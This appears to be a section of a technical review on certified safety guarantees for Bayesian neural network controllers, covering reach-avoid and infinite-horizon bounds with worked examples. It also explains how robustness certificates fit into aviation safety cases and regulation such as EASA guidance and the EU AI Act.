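Some driving systems use an end-to-end controller, a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) studies such controllers with BNNs. Its guarantees are statistical, like those of Cardelli and colleagues.

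In the preprint, Wicker and colleagues object that statistical bounds may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee over the whole posterior. For a controller that processes camera images, however, a statistical guarantee is more practical, because the number of sampled networks it needs does not grow with network size. Its main weakness is imprecision, since even an error of 0.05 in P_safe is large for a car. Clustered smoothing is another statistical option, though Figueiredo and colleagues did not test it on a BNN.

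### Reaching a target while avoiding obstacles

A robot can make a safe move at every step and still end up trapped, so its safety depends on the whole path. A reach-avoid guarantee gives a lower bound on the probability that the robot reaches a goal region within N steps without first entering an unsafe region. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute this bound when a BNN models the robot's movements.

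The BNN takes the current state and an action, and predicts the next state, with some added Gaussian noise. A separate policy chooses the action. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. It is 1 in the goal region and 0 in the unsafe region. For any other state,

V_k(x) = average of V_{k+1}(next state)

where the average is over the posterior and the noise. At the last step, V is 1 in the goal region and 0 everywhere else. The calculation starts there and works backwards.

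Since V has no closed form, the method divides the state space into cells and computes a lower bound K for each. It passes a whole cell through the BNN using the same bound propagation as for an ε-ball. A sampled network counts in full only if it sends every state in the cell to a state with a high enough bound at the next step.

Consider a one-dimensional example with a goal, a near cell, a far cell and an obstacle. The posterior is a list of ten equally probable networks, and the noise stays within its assumed limits 99% of the time. From the near cell, nine networks send every state to the goal and one may hit the obstacle. From the far cell, eight networks send every state to the near cell, one sends every state to the goal and one may hit the obstacle. With two steps available, the recursion runs as follows:

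| Steps left | Goal | Near cell | Far cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.891 | 0.99 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.099 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.891 | 0.99 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.891) = 0.805 |

Starting from the far cell, the robot therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 0.805 under this model.

The same recursion can improve the policy. Suppose another action in the far cell takes a wider route around the obstacle, and all ten networks predict that it moves every state in that cell to the near cell. This action's bound is 0.99 × 0.891 = 0.882, so it is the better choice, even though it never reaches the goal in one step. Repeating this comparison for every cell and every step gives a policy with the highest certified bound among the actions tested.

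In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) tested this synthesis method on a simulated point mass moving around obstacles. The state has two position dimensions and two velocity dimensions. They used HMC to train a BNN with one hidden layer of 50 units. They compared a policy learned by ordinary reinforcement learning with one synthesised by testing 100 actions in each cell.

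| Obstacle layout | Policy | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1, one obstacle | Learned | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| v1, one obstacle | Synthesised | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |
| v2, three obstacles | Learned | 80.5% | 0.192 | 48.4% |
| v2, three obstacles | Synthesised | 94% | 0.597 | 62.4% |
| Zigzag, five obstacles | Learned | 81.5% | 0.189 | 19.3% |
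| Zigzag, five obstacles | Synthesised | 100% | 0.710 | 91.0% |

The synthesised policies had higher bounds and also performed better in simulation, so the method improved their behaviour, not just how easily it could be verified. The average bound rose by a factor of 3.1 to 3.8. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction of a factor of eight to nine for one layout.

Some of the bounds look too high for the stated settings. The method assumes that the noise stays within its limits with probability 0.99 in each dimension, so in four dimensions each step multiplies the bound by at most 0.99⁴ = 0.961, and no cell outside the goal can have a higher bound. Yet for the synthesised policy in layout v1, the average over cells with a bound above zero is 0.789/0.808 = 0.976. That is possible only if the goal fills about a third of the state space and every other certified cell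 is one step away from it. The code may have left out the noise factor or used a different value. The gain in simulated success does not depend on this calculation.

### What a reach-avoid bound leaves out

Collision is a real hazard for robots, so a reach-avoid property is closer to practical safety than robustness within an ε-ball around an image. But the bound applies only to the BNN's predictions, and the real robot may move differently.

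For the learned policy in layout v1, Wicker and colleagues obtained an average bound of 0.399 with variational inference and 0.212 with HMC. The variational BNN was five to ten times less uncertain about the robot's movements, and they note that variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty. Its higher bound may therefore reflect an overconfident model more than a safer robot. With synthesised policies, the two bounds were nearly equal, at 0.762 for variational inference and 0.789 for HMC.

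The model also draws new weights at every step, which is common in this field but unrealistic. Suppose the posterior contains two equally probable networks. In the first, the robot can move from the start to a middle cell but no further. In the second, it can move only from the middle cell to the goal. With new weights at each step, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if one of the two networks describes the real robot throughout, the robot never reaches the goal. The certified bound can therefore exceed the probability of success for a robot whose dynamics are fixed but unknown.

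Computation is another limit. Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 processor cores, and synthesis took eight hours. In a four-dimensional state space, halving the cell width in every dimension multiplies the number of cells by 16. The 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues reports certificates for a simulated car with a 25-dimensional state space, but a full grid with ten cells per dimension would have 10²⁵ cells, so a certificate of this kind can't cover the whole space at a useful resolution.

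Taking more samples from the posterior can offset the effect of depth on the bound. With 12 units per layer, the average bound over half of layout v1 fell from 0.811 for one layer to 0.621 for three. When Wicker and colleagues took more samples, the three-layer bound rose to 0.867 and the run time increased by only half.

None of these BNNs was trained adversarially. The guarantees came from analysis after training and, for the synthesised policies, from choosing actions that the method could certify. Wicker and colleagues also describe a neural policy trained on the worst state in a small ball, which applies the idea of adversarial training to the controller and leaves the BNN unchanged.

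### Safety without a time limit

A reach-avoid bound weakens as the number of steps grows. If each step carries a 1% risk of failure, the probability of staying safe falls to 61% after 50 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. A guarantee for unlimited time has to rule out every possible failure.

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) make a BNN policy safe by changing its posterior. The system the policy controls is already known. They find a set of safe weights and reject any sampled network outside it. A second, deterministic network is the certificate. Such certificates usually mark out a region that contains the starting states and excludes the unsafe ones. If no permitted action can take the system out of the region in one step, the system can never leave it.

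The argument requires a system without unbounded noise, because Gaussian noise would eventually push the state out of any bounded region. Wicker and colleagues (2023) list this restriction to deterministic dynamics as a limitation of the method, along with the requirement that the posterior have a single peak.

Wicker and colleagues add in their conference paper on robustness that the method does not support Gaussian posteriors, whose weights are unbounded. As with the functional Lagrangian, a developer can avoid this problem by deploying the truncated posterior. If the safe set is a box and the weights are independent, the system can sample each weight within its limits without discarding any draws.

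Lechner and colleagues also use their method during reinforcement learning to avoid unsafe trajectories while the policy is still exploring. This could be valuable for a physical robot, which can damage itself or its surroundings during training. The researchers tested the method on reinforcement learning benchmarks.

| Task | Network size | Property | Bound | Deployment status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
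| Collision avoidance (2023) | 40 BNNs with 125 hidden units each | P_safe over the whole input space | Above 0.98 for 73.6% of boxes (in doubt) | Stored data only |
| Collision avoidance (2024) | 125 hidden units | P_safe around test encounters | About 0.8 on average with robust training | Stored data only |
| Chest X-rays (2024) | Two convolutional layers and 50 units | Decision robustness | Non-trivial at 16,384 input values, none at 50,176 | Stored data only |
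| Traffic signs (2023) | 471,000 parameters | Decision robustness at ε = 2/255 | 53.8% of 250 images (in doubt) | Stored data only |
| Traffic signs (2024) | Three-layer convolutional network | Decision robustness | Non-trivial up to ε = 0.001 | Stored data only |
| Point mass among obstacles (2023) | 50 hidden units | Reaching the goal without a collision | 0.60 to 0.79 on average with synthesised policies (partly in doubt) | Simulation only |
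| Control without a time limit (2021) | Similar to networks with 12 units per layer | Never entering an unsafe state | Certain for all weights in the safe set | Benchmark tasks only |

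## What safety assurance asks of a robustness guarantee

The case studies used stored data or simulators. Before an airline or a hospital could rely on such a system, its developer would have to convince a regulator that it is safe enough for a particular job. A robustness certificate can be part of that argument, but the developer has to connect it to a failure that could occur in service.

### From hazard to residual risk

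Developers usually set out the argument in a safety case. The UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a safety case as a logical structure for the evidence about a large system. This evidence covers both the development process and the product.

In an invented example, a neural network uses camera images to show pilots whether the runway ahead is clear. The hazard is a landing on an occupied runway that the network has classified as clear. The developer sets a requirement, for example that this happens in no more than one landing per million, and states the operating conditions, such as daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a particular camera. Tests under those conditions support claims about those conditions only, so the system also needs a way to detect when it is operating outside them.

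The developer then estimates how often the runway is occupied, how often the network misses the obstruction, and how often the pilot misses it too. If the two kinds of miss are independent, the product of these three rates is the residual risk, which must stay below the requirement. A robustness certificate applies only to the network's miss rate, and only to misses that small changes to the image would cause.

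Aviation safety assessments do not usually assign a failure rate to software. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that conventional assessments treat only hardware as failing at random and rely on a disciplined development process to keep software errors rare. When the safety assessment of a machine learning system is quantitative, EASA wants performance metrics that give "a conservative estimation of the probability of occurrence" of each type of failure. A robustness certificate does not provide that probability by itself.

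### What regulators and standards bodies require

EASA's main guidance on machine learning, Issue 02 of its concept paper, separates stability from robustness. Stability concerns fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, and the developer must verify it across the whole range of operating conditions. Robustness concerns adversarial inputs, inputs from outside the expected distribution, and adverse conditions such as snow and fog. Cofer (2023), in slides on work at Collins Aerospace, links adversarial inputs to stability instead, because they are small disturbances near data points. Under either classification, an ε-ball certificate helps with small disturbances but not with conditions such as snow and fog.

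EASA calls formal methods, which include the verifiers that produce certificates, a promising way to show robustness, but says current methods seem limited to local evaluations. A certificate for one input is a local evaluation. EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to find inputs that break a model, adding them to the training data and retraining. This is a form of adversarial training, and the retrained network needs new certificates.

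Neither the robustness objectives nor the safety-assessment guidance in Issue 02 mentions Bayesian methods, but EASA accepts that a model may estimate the uncertainty of its own outputs, and that a monitor that contributes to the safety case may use these estimates. It also distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the developer adds suitable data, from aleatory uncertainty, the randomness in the data themselves. The spread of a BNN's posterior is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty, but EASA handles this through requirements on the data and the learning process. A developer who presented a posterior as evidence would have to explain how it satisfies those requirements.

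EASA expects developers to freeze a model's weights after training and to show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer preserves its properties. It expects this second step to need formal methods or something similar. The UK's military aviation regulator, MAA (2025), also recommends fixed models for early systems. A BNN with a stored list of sampled networks fits these expectations well. If rounding errors on the new hardware can change the margin between two logits by at most 0.01, every certificate with a margin above 0.01 still holds after the conversion. A BNN that draws new weights for every prediction would need a further argument about its random number generator and the variation between draws.

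EASA's guidance currently excludes machine learning from the most critical aircraft functions, whatever certificate it has. Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, with level A for catastrophic failures and level B for the next most serious. EASA will at first accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain nothing at level A or B, and it intends to revisit this limit as experience grows.

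Issue 02 is guidance, but EASA is basing its rulemaking on it. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent, which would allow a BNN without giving it special status. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A September 2026 conference paper by EASA (2026) still describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. The industry is also developing a standard for machine learning on board aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, which was unfinished when *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) described it.

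The draft of Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. This could matter for the control policies in the case studies, because Issue 02 was not designed to cover them.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) supports formal proof most directly. Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. A developer could follow it to produce certificates in a recognised way, but would still have to decide how much robustness the product needs.

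ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, builds on the industry's existing safety standards and calls for an assurance argument about the AI system. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on AI-enabled medical devices treats evasion attacks, another name for adversarial inputs, as a cybersecurity risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, and they may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article doesn't mention Bayesian methods or formal proof, and it sets no numerical threshold. Most of the high-risk provisions were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to a Council of the EU document. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National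 Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft, with comments due by 12 August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | August 2023 | International standard |
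| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Publicly available specification, a step below a full standard |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | January 2025 | Issued as a draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | August 2024 | In force, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### From certified accuracy to a failure rate

Suppose the developer of the runway network tests it on 1,000 independent images of occupied runways, and a verifier certifies the answer "occupied" for 750 of them. A camera in service will almost never record an image inside the ε-ball around a test image, so we can learn very little about future landings from the individual certificates. The certified share is more useful because we can use it to estimate the share among all such images. Wilson's method, a standard way to compute an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of 72.2% to 77.6%.

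The interval assumes that the images are independent. If the 1,000 images were video frames from 20 landings, and all the frames from a landing passed or failed together, the test would contain only 20 independent results. If 15 of the 20 landings were certified, the interval would run from 53% to 89%.

The certified share also applies in service only if the test images resemble those the system will see there. Suppose the verifier certifies 80% of images taken in good light and 30% of those taken at dusk. A test set with 10% dusk images then gives a certified share of 75%, but at an airport where half the landings are at dusk, the share would be 55%. EASA therefore requires the test data to cover the whole range of operating conditions, and asks developers to monitor the system in service for signs that the data have changed.

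The uncertified share could be as high as 27.8%. Without other evidence, a cautious assessor has to assume that the network could miss the obstructions on all of these runways. If the runway is occupied in one landing out of 10,000, the network could miss the obstruction in 28 per million landings. The requirement allows one per million, so the network may miss obstructions on at most 1% of occupied runways, unless something else catches its mistakes.

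A pilot who noticed 97% of the obstructions that the network missed would reduce the risk to about 0.8 per million landings, which meets the requirement. But the haze that hides a vehicle from the camera can also hide it from the pilot. EASA warns developers who duplicate a function to check that the duplicates' errors are uncorrelated. The same warning applies within a BNN. Networks drawn from one posterior share an architecture and a training set, so averaging 20 of them does not provide 20 independent safeguards.

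The network may miss too many images even without perturbation. If it misses 20 of the 1,000 unperturbed images, its miss rate is about 2%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 3.1%. The whole interval is above the 1% limit, and certifying the other 980 images as robust would not lower the miss rate.

The requirement in the runway example is fairly lenient because occupied runways are rare. If the network steered the aircraft at every landing and any error was dangerous, it could make only one error per million landings. An uncertified share of 27.8% would then be 278,000 times the limit. Even if the verifier certified every image in the test set, the developer would need about three million independent images to support the requirement with 95% confidence.

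These calculations treat each landing as a random draw. An attacker who could choose when to strike would pick images the network handles badly, so a high certified share offers less protection against deliberate attacks than against random noise.

A bound on generalisation error, the gap between performance on training data and on new data, could in principle support the same step. EASA lets developers derive such a bound from the model's complexity or from validation data and use it to set safety margins, but wants them to check it on test data. It also cautions that these errors are averages. PAC-Bayes bounds belong to the complexity approach, and the adversarial versions are still too loose or too restricted in scope to replace a test set for a large BNN.

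Some developers hope to avoid statistics altogether. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a formal method from Collins Aerospace for bounding generalisation error. A developer can also divide the whole operating range into boxes and try to certify each one, as Wicker and colleagues did for collision avoidance, but this is practical only when there are few inputs, and a camera image has far too many.

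### Posterior probability and failure rates

Probabilistic robustness, P_safe, is a probability over the posterior for one input. It doesn't measure how often that input occurs or how often anything disturbs it, so a value of 0.98 doesn't imply a failure rate of 2%.

Suppose P_safe is exactly 0.98 for every input, and a manufacturer draws one network and installs it in a whole fleet of aircraft. If the same 2% of networks are unsafe at every input, there is a 98% chance that the fleet has no vulnerable inputs and a 2% chance that every input is vulnerable on every aircraft. Alternatively, the unsafe 2% might differ from input to input, so that every network is vulnerable at about 2% of inputs. P_safe is the same in both cases, but in the first, every aircraft could fail in the same way at once, a risk that safety engineers take particular care to avoid.

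Neither case gives a failure rate in service, which also depends on how often disturbances occur. If harmful disturbances affected one input in 100,000, independently of which inputs were vulnerable, the expected failure rate from this cause would be 0.02/100,000, or one in five million. The developer has to get the disturbance rate from data on the sensor and its surroundings. EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further research.

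Decision robustness is easier to use because a fixed set of networks gives one averaged decision for each input. The developer can therefore treat the BNN as a single deterministic component and count certified test inputs, as in the runway example.

### Whether the ε-ball is the right threat

Some researchers think norm-ball certificates solve the wrong problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most defences against small perturbations address an abstract game with little connection to real security. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and has no reason to keep the image within ε of the original. EASA's examples of snow and fog support the same criticism for accidental failures.

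Other researchers value certificates as evidence about one component. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024), who work at Airbus, point to guidance from aviation bodies that advocates formal methods as a means of compliance during training and later verification. Their example is a project by EASA and Collins Aerospace, described in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, that applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use its estimates on the ground. The partners checked stability, robustness and intended behaviour, and concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle large models.

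The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a certificate's value to a safety case depends largely on how ε was chosen. If a sensor's specification limits its error to 2%, a developer can set ε to match, and a certificate then covers every error within that limit. The radius of 1/255 used for the CIFAR-10 photographs reflects what the verifier can prove and doesn't correspond to a particular hazard. A developer should therefore choose ε from the hazard analysis first and then see how many inputs the verifier can certify. If it can certify very few, the safety case needs other evidence for that hazard.

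A certificate is irrelevant if the attacker goes outside the ball, as critics rightly say, but attacks inside it are still a recognised concern. EASA lists evasion attacks that use small perturbations among the security risks developers should consider, and asks developers to verify that their countermeasures work. A certificate is stronger evidence of this than a failed attack, because an attack can fail when it is itself faulty, as happened with BNNs. However, the certificate covers only the certified inputs.

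### Certificates as runtime checks

A developer can also compute certificates while the system is running and trigger a fallback when one fails. These certificates cover a ball around each new image, while test certificates cover only old images. The true label is unknown at that point, so the certificate shows only that the decision is the same throughout the ball, and that decision may be wrong.

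In the runway example, only the answer "clear" needs a check, since "occupied" already leads to a warning. Suppose the network wrongly reports "clear" for 20 of the 1,000 occupied runways, and 12 of these answers fail the check because they are close to the decision boundary. The system warns the pilot in those 12 cases, leaving 8 dangerous misses, or 0.8%. That is below the 1% limit, but the 95% interval extends to 1.6%. The developer would need about 10,000 images with the same miss rate to bring the upper end below 1%.

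The drawback of this check is false alarms. If a quarter of clear runways also fail it, the pilot gets a needless warning each time and may soon start ignoring the warnings. EASA notes that people can trust a system too little as well as too much. An attacker could also cause false alarms by adding noise that makes the check fail. A false alarm is safer than a hidden error but could still close a runway.

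A fallback that is used often must be very reliable, because much of the system's safety then depends on it. If a system is allowed one dangerous failure per million decisions and hands a quarter of its decisions to the fallback, the fallback can fail in at most four per million of the cases it receives, even if the network never makes a mistake. A related suggestion in the MAA notice is to design the system so that an AI component is less critical, for example by giving it a role in which its errors do less harm.

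A verifier that runs on board must be fast. Interval bounds may be fast enough for a small BNN, but a verifier that needs minutes per image is too slow. Looser bounds are still safe to use in this role, but more cases then go to the fallback.

A BNN can supplement a robustness certificate with a second check, deferring cases in which its predictive entropy is high. This may catch some of the wrong predictions that are certified as robust, especially on inputs unlike the training data. But both checks use the same posterior, so they can fail together. The developer would have to test the combination on labelled data and count the wrong decisions that pass both checks.
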